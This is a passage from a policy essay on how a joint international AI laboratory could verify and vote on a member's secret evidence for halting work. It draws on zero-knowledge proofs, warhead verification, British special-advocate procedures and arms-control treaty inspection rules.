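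A member can commit to its file by publishing a hash, which any laptop can compute in seconds. It could do this on the day it requests the halt, even if it needs another week to negotiate access to the file. The opposing members could then be sure it had not rewritten the file to suit the panel's questions.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and nuclear warheads

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers came up with the idea in the mid-1980s, as Bischoff explains in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*. The version that physicists devised for nuclear disarmament is easier to picture.

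Suppose a treaty requires a country to dismantle some of its warheads. Inspectors must confirm that each object the country presents is a real warhead without learning its design. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on instruments that would measure plutonium behind an "information barrier" and show the inspectors only a red or green light. These had the same weakness as a sealed computer, because both sides had to trust the electronics inside the box.

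In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method for checking whether an object is a real warhead in which the instruments never record the secret. The inspectors send neutrons through the object, and detectors on the far side count how many get through at each point. Those counts would normally reveal the design, so the owner secretly loads each detector beforehand with the number needed to bring a real warhead's count up to an agreed total. If the total is 1,000 and a real warhead lets 600 neutrons through at one point, the owner loads that detector with 400. A real warhead then produces about 1,000 at every point, and the inspectors see a blank picture. A fake that lets 450 neutrons through at that point produces 850 instead of about 1,000.

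The owner could try to load the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspectors also have a reference warhead that they trust, perhaps one they chose at random from a deployed missile. The owner prepares two supposedly identical sets of detectors, and the inspectors toss a coin to decide which set goes behind the reference and which behind the object. An owner who has loaded one set to suit a fake has a one-in-two chance of escaping detection, which falls to 1 in 1,024 after ten rounds. In 2016 researchers demonstrated the method with patterns of metal cubes instead of warheads, but no treaty has used it.

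### Google's secret attack

Researchers have already used a zero-knowledge proof to announce a new technical danger. A large enough quantum computer could break elliptic curve cryptography, which protects cryptocurrencies and much of the internet. In March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues estimated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that this would take fewer than half a million physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. No machine of that size exists yet, but previous estimates were almost 20 times higher.

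The team, most of them at Google, withheld the central part of the attack because they thought attackers might use it. But they worried that an estimate without evidence could needlessly damage confidence in cryptocurrencies. A member that halts work would have much the same problem. Google also consulted the US government before publishing, according to Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*.

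Babbush and colleagues wrote a program to test a secret design on about 9,000 random problems and count the resources the design used. They committed to their design by publishing its hash. The program generated the problems from the design, so any change to the design also changed the problems, which made it impractical to tailor a faulty design to an easy test. A design that failed on 1% of such problems would have had practically no chance of passing. Special software then produced a short proof, which anyone could check, that the program had run correctly and the design had passed. The team acknowledged that this leaked two general facts about the design, but both were already common in published work.

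In April, the security company Trail of Bits used mistakes in Google's checking program to produce a valid proof of a false claim, as described in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026). Google fixed the program, and its scientific findings still stood. In June, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published a design similar to Google's in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). His design needed slightly more qubits but fewer operations. Ivezic, in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026), wrote that the secret lasted 63 days, compared with the "few days" in Bischoff's account. By September, designs published in *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) needed fewer qubits and fewer operations than Google's.

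Craig Gidney, who designed Google's circuits, concluded that the team should have published openly. One of his reasons, as Ivezic recounts, was that people find a problem much easier to solve once they know a solution exists. Another was that adversaries can learn from the proof whom to threaten for the secret. At a joint laboratory, those people would be the halting member's researchers.

Schrottenloher might have found the design about as soon without the announcement, because he was already an expert on the problem and Google's team had published the main technique in an earlier paper. Still, a halting member that demonstrates a hidden method should probably expect it to stay secret for months at most, and use that time to prepare a defence.

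As of 2026, this kind of proof is practical when a fairly short program can check the secret. It might work for a software flaw, but is unlikely to work for a training recipe, because checking a recipe means training a model. A proof about a frontier model's behaviour would also take a great deal of computation. "zkLLM: Zero Knowledge Proofs for Large Language Models" (2024) reports proving a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. A hacking test might need many thousands of passes through a much larger model.

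### When the test itself is bad

A yes-or-no answer can hide a badly designed test. If the copies of power-station equipment still had their factory passwords, almost any recent model could get in. The sealed computer would correctly output "yes", and a zero-knowledge proof of the result would be valid, but neither would show that the new model was unusually dangerous. Baker and colleagues make the broader point that even if states can verify a test score, they need a separate analysis to decide whether the test addresses the risk they care about.

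The members can reduce this problem by agreeing on the test beforehand, preferably when they set up the laboratory and nobody knows who will want the first halt. They would decide what kind of equipment the model must attack, what help it may have, how many trials to run and what score counts as dangerous. If the threshold is 8 successes in 20 trials, a model with a true success rate of 70% would reach it more than 99% of the time, while a model with a rate of 5% would almost never reach it.

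Whoever demonstrates the danger should publish the testing program and keep only the prompts secret. Trail of Bits could find Google's mistakes within about two weeks because the checking program was public. The test also needs controls. It should return "no" for an older model known to lack the ability and "yes" for a skilled human given the same tools.

A member that opposes the halt could build the target and hide a long random code inside it. The panel would then run the model against the target in the sealed room. If the correct code came out, the opposing member would know that the model had got in, without seeing how, and couldn't reasonably complain that the target was too easy. Because that member might make the target impossibly hard, the panel could choose at random from targets built by several members.

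The members can't agree in advance on a test for a danger that nobody has foreseen. For those cases, they could settle the general rules in advance and have the panel read and approve the particular test. A "no" should not count as proof that the model is safe, because the model may have the ability and the testers may never have found the prompt that reveals it.

### Bird flu, 2011–2012

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier described his results at a conference in September. Both teams submitted papers to leading journals, and the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a group of outside advisers, to read them.

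In December the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions but remove the details that would let someone repeat the work. The advice was not binding, but the journals were willing to consider it if the government found a way to give the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them.

Nobody could set up a system in time to share the full papers only with selected readers. It would have required deciding who qualified, in which countries, and who would hold the papers. American export controls added a legal problem, because they are stricter for research restricted to selected readers than for published research. Countries where H5N1 was circulating had also supplied samples and expected to share in what scientists learned from them. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly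 because they saw no practical way to share the details selectively.

The American board read revised versions in March. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 in favour of Fouchier's. *Nature* published the first in May and *Science* the second in June. The lack of a sharing system was only part of the reason for the board's support. The revised papers also explained the public health benefits better and made clear that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. News reports had led many people to think they had, and outsiders had found it hard to correct that exaggeration while the papers were secret.

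A joint laboratory with a receiving office and a standing list of cleared readers would already have the system that was missing in 2012. But it would still have trouble hiding the main idea. People already knew the experiment had worked by the time the board advised removing the details.

### Encryption, November and December 2026

In late 2026, outside experts checked one hazardous discovery about encryption before publication. Governments announced others but kept the details secret. The published work concerned lattice cryptography, which includes ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American standards meant to resist quantum computers. An AI model at Anthropic had found a new quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind them.

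The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) reviewed the results. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes CIRG as a new panel of 21 experts. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the date Anthropic shared the results. Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026) and Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026) report what officials said about the other discoveries.

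| Date | What happened | Who had the details |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November | Anthropic shared its lattice results | Anthropic and several CIRG members |
| Before 30 November | Anthropic also showed them to the US government | The same people and US officials |
| 30 November | Anthropic published the results and CIRG its assessment | Everyone |
| 2 December | US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed other discoveries | The companies and the US government |
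| 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed a separate discovery, which it had learned of through classified channels | Not public |

Secrecy was already breaking down before Anthropic published. Researchers had speculated for days about a "bombshell", and on 30 November the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi announced he had seen the unreleased paper, according to Raw Story's *'Very significant': Cryptographer claims he's seen Anthropic's AI code-breaking paper* (2026).

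CIRG found that the attack would take vastly more computing than the best known attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the weakest versions of the two standards. CIRG expected the attack to improve, but recommended continuing the move to the new standards. Others could check this, and the next day Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits read the published work and reached the same basic conclusion in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026). The NCSC agreed the day after that, according to Woollacott's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (2026).

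The public learned much less about the unpublished discoveries. Three American agencies said they affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". One of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), nevertheless told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption immediately. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said the discovery was new and valid but refused to name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer.

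The warning caused predictable confusion. Some people connected it with Anthropic's paper, until Whitehouse said the two were separate. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The NSA had also published a list of encryption methods to remove from sensitive systems, but did not say that anyone had broken them. The list might therefore point attackers towards the discoveries or be unrelated to them.

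Support from other organisations did not settle the matter. ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the companies that backed the call, but AI companies had made the original disclosures. The NCSC had heard about the discovery from the Americans, so its confirmation is much stronger evidence if its own experts checked the work.

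Withholding the details may well be right, since organisations can take years to replace encryption already in use. But the officials could have let a panel like CIRG read the discoveries in confidence and publish a short verdict on whether the attacks worked and how urgently people should respond, without naming any algorithms.

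## Letting opposing members answer evidence they cannot see

A review panel can test a sealed file without help from the members that want the work to continue, but those members may know something the panel doesn't, such as why a suspicious building needs so much cooling. Iran complained for years that it could not properly answer documents it had seen only on a screen. Courts hear the same complaint when a government relies on secret evidence. In Britain, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate reads the evidence and contests it for the party that is not allowed to see it.

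### How the British procedure works

Britain introduced special advocates in 1997 for appeals against deportation on national security grounds. The *Justice and Security Act 2013* extended the system to civil cases in the higher courts, including claims for damages. Until then, the government could ask a judge to exclude secret evidence from such a case, and if the judge agreed, neither side could use it. Ministers complained that this forced them to settle claims they might have been able to defend, according to the retired judge Duncan Ouseley's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022).

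A current example is the lawsuit that Abu Faraj al-Libi, whom the United States holds at Guantánamo Bay, has brought against the British government. He alleges that its intelligence agencies sent questions for his interrogators to ask him while the CIA was mistreating him in secret prisons. The judge, Martin Chamberlain, set out the case's history in a June ruling, *Al-Libi v Home Office* (Chamberlain, 2026).

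The government starts by asking the High Court for a declaration that it may apply to withhold evidence. The judge must find that someone would otherwise have to disclose material damaging to national security, and that a declaration would serve "the fair and effective administration of justice". Arguments about particular documents come later. In al-Libi's case, the government applied on 29 May 2024 and, because he consented, got its declaration six days later.

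The Attorney General, who is also the government's chief legal adviser, appoints the special advocate. In the early 2000s some terrorism suspects refused to deal with advocates whom the government's own adviser had picked. Excluded parties now nearly always choose their advocate from a list of cleared lawyers. Al-Libi chose two, Tim Buley and Rachel Toney. They represent his interests but do not take instructions from him and are not responsible to him.

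Until the government hands over the secret material, the advocates can talk freely with the party and its ordinary lawyers. After that, an advocate who wants to ask the party a question needs permission from the court or, under an arrangement dating from 2016, agreement from the government's lawyers. Either way, the government sees the wording first. The party can still write to the advocate, who may acknowledge the letter but needs permission to answer it. If there are two advocates, one can read the material while the other stays in touch with the party for a while.

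The advocates then argue for more disclosure. They list the passages they think the party could safely see, the government responds to each, and the judge settles any disagreements. In the High Court's *Witness IIA126 v Chair of the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan* (2026), for example, special advocates asked the judge to move documents from the closed part of the case to the open part. Sometimes the party instead receives a summary, which courts call a gist, or a question that points to an issue without revealing why it matters. Under the 2013 Act, a judge must let the government withhold anything whose disclosure would damage national security, however much it would help the other side, unless this would breach the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights.

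A judge may also refuse permission to withhold a document. The government can still keep the document secret, but then cannot rely on it. If the document would have helped the other side, the judge can order the government to abandon a point or make a concession.

The excluded party and its lawyers can attend the open hearings but not the closed ones, where the advocate can cross-examine witnesses. The judge then writes an open judgment for everyone and a closed one for the government and the advocate. Before the open judgment goes out, the government has five days to object that something in it is still secret.

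### How much the excluded party has a right to know

An advocate who cannot question the client may miss an obvious answer. The senior judge Lord Bingham compared the job to "taking blind shots at a hidden target". Chamberlain, who was a special advocate before he became a judge, gave an example in a 2012 article quoted in *Special Advocates* (Sandhurst, 2023). A client is accused of meeting a terrorist at a particular time. The advocate cannot ask the client whether he was there, so neither the advocate nor the court will learn that he had an alibi.

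The European Court of Human Rights set a minimum for disclosure in *A v United Kingdom* (2009), a case about foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained without trial. The court held that special advocates could make up for some secrecy, but that each detainee needed enough information about the allegations to give his advocate effective instructions. Four of the men had not received enough. One of them, for example, knew that the government objected to large sums passing through his bank account, but the evidence connecting the money to terrorism was secret. He could explain the money, but could not answer the claim that it was connected to terrorism.

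Four months later, in *AF (No 3)*, the House of Lords applied the rule to control orders, which imposed curfews and other restrictions on suspects without a criminal trial. *Justice and Security in the United Kingdom* (Tomkins, 2014) reports that one of the judges, Lord Phillips, explained that a trial could be fair even if the suspect never learned the details or sources of the evidence. But if the suspect could not be told the minimum, the government had to do without the evidence, even if disclosure would really have harmed national security. The government later revoked AF's order rather than tell him more.

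The rule covers only cases in which a state severely restricts somebody's freedom, including orders that freeze a person's assets. In *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), an immigration officer claimed discrimination after he lost his security clearance because police had arrested two of his relatives in a terrorism investigation. The Supreme Court held that he had no automatic right to the same minimum, so a claimant like him can lose without ever finding out why. Ouseley reports that judges have usually taken the same view of claims under the 2013 Act, because the excluded party in those claims is suing the government.

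### Reasons that were too vague or had nothing behind them

The European Union's highest court approached the problem differently in *Kadi II* (2013). Yassin Kadi was a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen because a United Nations committee had listed him as a supporter of al-Qaeda. He had won an earlier case in 2008 because the EU had given him no reasons for the freeze. The European Commission then sent him the UN committee's short summary of reasons, considered his reply and kept the freeze without ever having seen the evidence behind the summary.

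The court asked whether each reason was specific enough to answer and whether any evidence supported it. It found the allegation that Kadi had owned firms in Albania that passed money to extremists too vague, because it did not identify the firms, the extremists or the dates. The other reasons were specific enough. One was that he had held shares in a Bosnian bank where people might have planned an attack on an American facility in Saudi Arabia. But Kadi denied the allegations, and the EU produced no evidence for them. He did not have to prove that no such planning had taken place at the bank. A single specific, well-supported reason could have justified the freeze, but the court found none and ruled in his favor.

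The judges accepted that some evidence might have to stay secret. An authority could show it to the court alone, and if the court agreed that it was sensitive, Kadi might receive only a summary. The court would then consider whether his inability to respond made the evidence less convincing. If the authority refused to show the court the evidence, the judges would base their decision only on the evidence that had been disclosed.

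*Kadi II* is a close precedent for a joint laboratory whose members vote on an open summary. Like the Commission in that case, they would be acting on a text that someone else wrote from evidence they had not seen. A good summary meets the court's demand for specific reasons, but only the sealed file can show whether evidence supports them. If the halting member gives five reasons, the other members should know which ones the panel could confirm, since one confirmed reason may be enough to justify the halt.

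### What Ouseley found, and why the advocates stopped taking cases

Parliament required a review of the 2013 Act after five years. Ouseley's review covered 25 June 2013 to 24 June 2018, when there were 54 applications for a declaration, 35 in England and Wales and 19 in Northern Ireland. Judges granted most of them. They never used their discretion to refuse a declaration when the conditions were met, and never revoked one.

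Ouseley concluded that the Act was doing what Parliament intended, for both sides. Without it, many cases could not have gone ahead, or the government would have had to settle them. He also cited a legal challenge to British arms sales to Saudi Arabia that campaigners won on appeal because the court could consider secret material that helped them. At a joint laboratory, the secret evidence might likewise contain the opposing members' best argument.

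Ouseley's terms of reference did not let him ask whether Parliament should have created the procedure. His conclusion about the cases is stronger than his evidence supports. One of the procedure's main aims was to let the government defend damages claims in court, yet his list contained no damages claim that it had defended to a full trial. The government tended to settle after the judge had decided what it would have to disclose, but before it disclosed anything. The special advocates took the number of settlements as a sign that the Act had failed. Ouseley replied, correctly, that nobody could know how the cases would have ended without the Act, but this also makes it hard to call the Act a success.

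The most urgent of his 20 recommendations was to give special advocates more staff, training and secure facilities, especially in Northern Ireland. He also wanted a searchable database of summaries of closed judgments, because government lawyers and advocates were relying on memory to find earlier rulings. Another recommendation was to let advocates attend settlement talks.

The advocates had told him in 2021 that the government's failures made the procedure more unfair than it needed to be. Tomkins describes some of their older complaints, including that in practice they could not call their own evidence and that they struggled to persuade judges that material the government called secret was safe to release. Angus McCullough, one of the most experienced advocates, announced in *The Special Advocate* (McCullough, 2023) that he would take no new cases. *Secret Justice* (McCullough, 2024)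 reports that in April 2024, 25 advocates, most of those practising in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, told the Attorney General that they would not take new cases either. Their pay rates had not changed since 2001.

The government replied the following month in the Ministry of Justice's *Closed Material Procedure* (2024), promising the database, more training and an office for advocates in Belfast. It refused to let advocates attend settlement talks, partly because they might accidentally reveal secret information in an unsecured room. In *Washed-up*, McCullough (2024) complained that many of the promises had no dates or concrete steps.

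New court rules took effect on 12 September 2025 (Civil Procedure Rule Committee, 2025). They let advocates contact a wider range of people, and provided for the government to submit a draft summary of its secret defence when it applies for a declaration (LexisNexis, *England and Wales Dispute Resolution*, 2025). That December the Civil Procedure Rule Committee agreed a further rule, planned for April 2026, that would let advocates set out their own case in a closed written statement.

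Then, in January 2026, government employees took files from the safe of an advocate, Toney. She had been using her files from an earlier, similar case to argue that the government should search more widely for documents about al-Libi, and in December Chamberlain had ruled in her favour. Lawyers at MI6 wanted the files back. When they heard that she might ask the judge to let her keep them, they discussed reporting her to her vetting officer. On 20 January three officials, including one from the legal team defending the government against al-Libi, went to her office while she was out, removed the files and deleted a folder from her secure laptop.

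Chamberlain found that the MI6 officers had real security reasons and had not acted for an improper purpose, but he called it "glaringly inappropriate" that anyone from the opposing team had gone through her safe. The officials had sealed the papers in tamper-proof bags, and no opposing lawyer had read them. The government returned the files after a February hearing and later apologised. Chamberlain also ruled that advocates need permission to use secret documents from one case in another. He thought the office that supports special advocates should have resisted the collection, but its staff work for the same department as the government's lawyers.

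### A promise of secrecy that stopped a trial

The International Criminal Court's first trial nearly collapsed over evidence that the prosecutor had promised not to release. Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, was charged with using child soldiers. The court's rules let the prosecutor accept documents in confidence, solely as leads to new evidence. He had accepted many this way, mostly from the United Nations, which had staff in the Congo to protect. More than 200 of these documents contained material that might help Lubanga's defence.

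Lubanga had a right to such material, but the UN and other suppliers would not agree to its release, and at first would not even let the judges read it. The judges therefore could not decide whether a trial without it would be fair. On 13 June 2008, ten days before the trial was due to open, they halted the case. They soon ordered Lubanga's release, though he stayed in custody during the appeal. The suppliers then agreed to let the judges see everything, the case resumed in November, and the trial opened in January 2009. The court convicted him in 2012.

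The prosecutor promised secrecy without first settling what would happen if fairness required disclosure. A receiving office could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it accepts intercepted messages about a hidden data centre on the condition that only the panel reads them, and one message suggests that the building belongs to a bank. The accused member should have the benefit of that message, but the office has promised not to reveal it. Before depositing anything, the halting member should therefore agree that the special advocate and whoever rules on disclosure may read the whole file. It should also accept in writing that it may later have to choose between revealing a fact and giving up part of its case.

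### An advocate for a state

In Britain, the government usually both holds the secret evidence and grants the advocate's security clearance. That arrangement would not work at a joint laboratory, because the opposing members would suspect an advocate cleared by the halting member alone of favoring it. An opposing member could use one of its own officials instead, but the halting member would expect that official to pass the evidence to their government. The official might have no choice, since China's 2017 intelligence law, for example, requires citizens to assist the state's intelligence work.

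The receiving office could keep a standing pool of advocates from countries that are not parties to the likely disputes, and staff from several members would carry out the clearance checks. Each member would remove a few names when the laboratory sets up the pool. With 30 candidates and nine members striking two each, at least 12 would remain, and an opposing member could later choose any of them. The pool would also save time. In the Afghanistan case, the claimant asked for documents in September 2025, but the advocates did not receive the secret material until about mid-January. In an earlier ruling, *Witness IIA126 v The Chairman of the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan*, the High Court described their appointment as "unavoidably lengthy".

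Members may oppose a halt for different reasons. One may be the state implicated by the evidence, while the others just want the model. If one advocate represented them all, fewer people would read the file, but that advocate might have to choose between defending the accused state and conceding its guilt to save the project. It would be safer to give the accused state its own advocate and let the rest share one. In the Afghanistan case, the claimant and the Afghan families each have their own advocate.

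After what happened to Toney, the advocates' notes need a separate vault that neither the halting member nor the staff who handle its file can open. This is harder if the sealed file stays in a secure room in the halting member's country, because the notes would contain the same secrets and might have to stay there too. They could be kept in that room in a locked container, with the advocates' support staff holding the key. The halting member should also be unable to cancel an advocate's clearance during a case. If it suspects a leak, it can complain to the receiving office's auditors.

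A lawyer alone would be little use against a capability finding, because challenging it requires finding flaws in the test. The advocate therefore also needs an engineer with security clearance, time on the laboratory's isolated computers and the right to request another run of the test. Without these, the advocate would face the problem Tomkins describes of having a formal right to bring evidence but no practical way to get any.

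Taking instructions is harder, because the advocate can't reply to the opposing member after reading the file. Before reading it, the advocate can ask the member for everything that might conceivably matter. A government accused of running a secret data centre could supply electricity records, chip purchases and the purpose of every large computing site on its territory, without knowing which site is in question. It can keep sending material after the advocate has read the file. A government has officials who can try to prepare an answer to every possible accusation, which an ordinary person could hardly do.

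If the advocate still needs an answer, the question could go through someone who checks that it reveals nothing secret. The question could be disguised by asking about ten buildings when only one is under suspicion. The accused state probably won't be able to tell which building prompted the question if the accusation is false, but it will recognise its own secret site at once if the accusation is true. So the disguise can protect details such as how the halting member found the building, but it can't be relied on to hide the building itself.

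### Who can make a state disclose or drop a point?

A British judge can make the government choose between disclosing evidence and losing the benefit of it. International courts have less power over states. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice asked Britain for naval orders about its warships' passage through Albanian waters. Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy, and the court drew no conclusion from the refusal.

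A joint laboratory has an advantage over that court, because the halting member wants the laboratory's work stopped. The founding agreement could create a disclosure judge, perhaps a retired judge from a non-member country whom all the members approve in advance. The judge could not force the halting member to hand over documents, but could decide which evidence the panel may consider. If the member refused to reveal a fact that fairness required, the receiving office would remove the related evidence from the panel's file, which it could do without any government having to obey an order.

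Suppose the sealed test logs show that in 9 of the model's 14 successful attacks on power-station equipment, the testers had accidentally left a password in the prompt. The advocate finds this and asks to include it in the open summary. The disclosure judge agrees because publishing it would not help an attacker. The halting member could then publish the fact or concede that only 5 of the 20 trials count as successes, but it could not keep claiming 14.

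Keeping the disclosure judge off the review panel would help, because experts who have read an alarming intercept will find it hard to ignore after the halting member withdraws it. Ouseley preferred to keep the same judge throughout a case, because a judge who knows the material works faster and makes fewer mistakes. In a joint laboratory, the panel could avoid much of the delay by starting with the undisputed evidence while the disclosure judge rules on the rest.

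The power to exclude evidence is more dangerous here than in most courts. A government that drops a damages claim to protect an informant loses money, whereas a halting member that drops a true warning may allow the laboratory to finish training a model that can disable a power grid. The disclosure judge should therefore first ask whether the panel can establish the same fact in another way, by repeating the test or buying satellite images, so that the members have evidence nobody needs to withdraw. Intelligence that cannot be disclosed or replaced could still serve as a tip for further inquiries.

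### Whether states need as much protection as people

One could argue that governments need none of this. A state cannot go to prison, and it has diplomats, lawyers and often its own spies. It joined the laboratory voluntarily and agreed to the rules. British courts already disclose less to people with less at stake, as in Tariq's case, and delaying a training run does much less harm than detaining someone for years without trial.

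There are good reasons not to copy the *AF (No 3)* minimum into every halt dispute. That rule exists largely because of what the state can do to a person, and a government that merely disagrees about a model's safety does not face that threat. A government can also brief an advocate in advance much better than an individual can, although this is truer of the United States than of a small member with no large intelligence service.

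A right to reply protects the accused, but it also helps find mistakes, and accusations against governments can be mistaken too. The accused state may be the only one that knows what its building is for. Unlike a detainee, a state that loses without an explanation can withdraw its money and researchers, or continue the work at home, where nobody else can inspect it. Even a correct halt might then make the danger worse.

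The minimum should therefore depend mainly on what the opposing member could add if it knew more:

| Evidence | What the opposing member could contribute | What it should learn at a minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence that it is cheating | An innocent explanation, records, access to a site | The alleged activity, the site and a rough period |
| A capability finding | Flaws in the test, results from its own testing | The type of task, the number of trials, the help the model had and the controls |
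| Hazardous technical detail | Very little without learning the method | That the panel and the advocate's engineer have examined the method, and whether they agree |

If the secret evidence supports an accusation of cheating, the opposing member should receive a summary detailed enough to challenge it. This is close to the rule in *AF (No 3)*, and the halting member may sometimes have to drop the accusation to protect its source. If the evidence is a dangerous training method, however, any summary detailed enough to challenge properly would give the method away. The advocate's engineer would have to do nearly all the challenging, so the opposing member needs a real choice of engineer as well as of lawyer.

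## Voting on evidence that most members have not seen

After the review panel has examined the sealed file and the special advocate has contested it, the members must decide whether to stop the work. Most of the ministers and officials who vote will have seen none of the evidence, so they will rely on what other people tell them about it. The decision will also depend, probably more than they expect, on the rule for what happens if too few of them vote either way.

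### What the voters can read

Every member can receive the open summary, the panel's conclusions and a statement from the special advocate. The halting member writes the summary, so voters will rely mostly on the panel to learn whether it is true.

The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, uses a worldwide network of seismic and other stations to detect tests. According to the American government's commentary in FAS's *Article IV*, the treaty organisation's staff analyse the data and send it to every member, but may not state a conclusion about whether anyone broke the treaty. This is workable because each government can study the same data itself. Members of a joint laboratory cannot study the sealed file, so the panel has to tell them what it shows and how confident the experts are.

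The panel should also say what it could have missed. In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. Robert Floyd, the head of the test ban organisation, initially said that no station had detected an event indicative of an explosion. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese research institute JIIA, says it is unclear why he chose this wording. Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026) reports that on 17 February Floyd said the organisation's network had detected two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart. Both were far below the equivalent of 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly the smallest explosion the network can reliably detect, and the data could not show what caused them. Someone who heard only Floyd's first statement could easily have thought it cleared China.

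Voters also need to know about any dissent and who holds it. In October 2002, shortly before Congress voted to authorise war with Iraq, American intelligence agencies produced a secret assessment and a shorter public one. Both covered the aluminium tubes that Colin Powell later described to the Security Council. The secret version recorded that the Department of Energy, which had the government's leading experts on enrichment machinery, thought the tubes were probably not for enriching uranium. The public version said only that "some" specialists believed this. A panel that splits four to one should therefore say whether the dissenter is its only specialist in the subject.

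The advocate's statement should list each point the advocate contested and what the panel decided about it. One entry might read, "I argued that the cooling equipment would suit an ordinary cloud company. The panel disagreed, by three votes to two." The statement should also list any request that the halting member or the disclosure judge refused. The receiving office would have to check the statement for secrets. The halting member could ask the office to remove a revealing detail, but not the fact that the advocate disagreed.

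### Two treaties with opposite voting rules

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the test ban treaty both let one state demand an inspection of another, and both let a council of member states vote on the demand. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article IX* sets out the Convention's procedure, called a challenge inspection. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope. The Centre for International Law's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) requires at least 30 council members to vote for an inspection before it can go ahead.

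| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 41 | 51 |
| Votes needed | 31 to stop the inspection | 30 to start it |
| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| An abstention helps | The state asking for the inspection | The accused state |
| The two states in dispute | Take no part in the decision | May join the discussion without voting |
| Later control | A review of whether the request was abusive | After about 25 days, 26 votes can end the inspection |

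Abstentions matter a great deal when the evidence is secret, because a government that has not seen it and wants to offend neither side has a strong reason to abstain. If 15 members of each council supported an inspection, 10 opposed it and the rest abstained, the chemical weapons inspection would go ahead but the nuclear inspection would not.

The treaties also differ in how much evidence the requesting state must provide. A request under the Convention must name the state to be inspected, identify the rule it may have broken, and describe the size and type of the site and the nature and circumstances of the suspected breach. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives the full list, which includes "all appropriate information" behind the concern, a phrase that leaves plenty of room for argument.

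In the OPCW's *Notification Formats in Challenge Inspection* (1997), member states tried to clarify what a state might provide when it requests an inspection. Their examples include the chemicals or equipment involved, the period of the suspected activity, and chemical traces coming from the site. None of these examples covers how the state found out, and the members described the list as "neither comprehensive nor prescriptive". A state could probably write a valid request containing little more than an open summary.

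The state requesting an inspection can withhold the location at first. The inspected state must learn the site at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country, and the council must be told by then too. On the request form, the requesting state has to give only the site's size and type. The council may therefore have to decide whether a request is abusive before it knows where the inspectors are going. This gives the accused state less time to remove evidence, though it would be a strange way to decide whether somebody is guilty.

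The test ban treaty requires much more. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* requires the request to include the estimated time and coordinates of the suspected explosion, with margins of error, and "all data upon which the request is based". The organisation's head passes the request to the accused state within six hours and to every other member within 24. A government that used a secret sensor would have to share its readings with almost every country, or leave them out and rely on other evidence.

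The treaty also requires a state to base its request on data from the international network, technical information from its own satellites and sensors, or both. On a natural reading, a spy's report would not be enough by itself. FAS records that some negotiators wanted to exclude nationally collected data, while the United States and several others insisted on allowing it.

### Neither procedure has been used

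No government had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The organisation still trains inspectors for one. Governments have instead asked it for other kinds of missions, including in Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, under arrangements made for each case.

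The test ban inspection is not available because the treaty is not in force. The treaty needs ratification by 44 named states, and The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reported in September that nine of them have not ratified it. The United States and China are among the nine. When Washington accused Beijing, neither government could have asked for inspectors, partly because neither had ratified the treaty. Liang reports that the Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR examined the 2020 signal and could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

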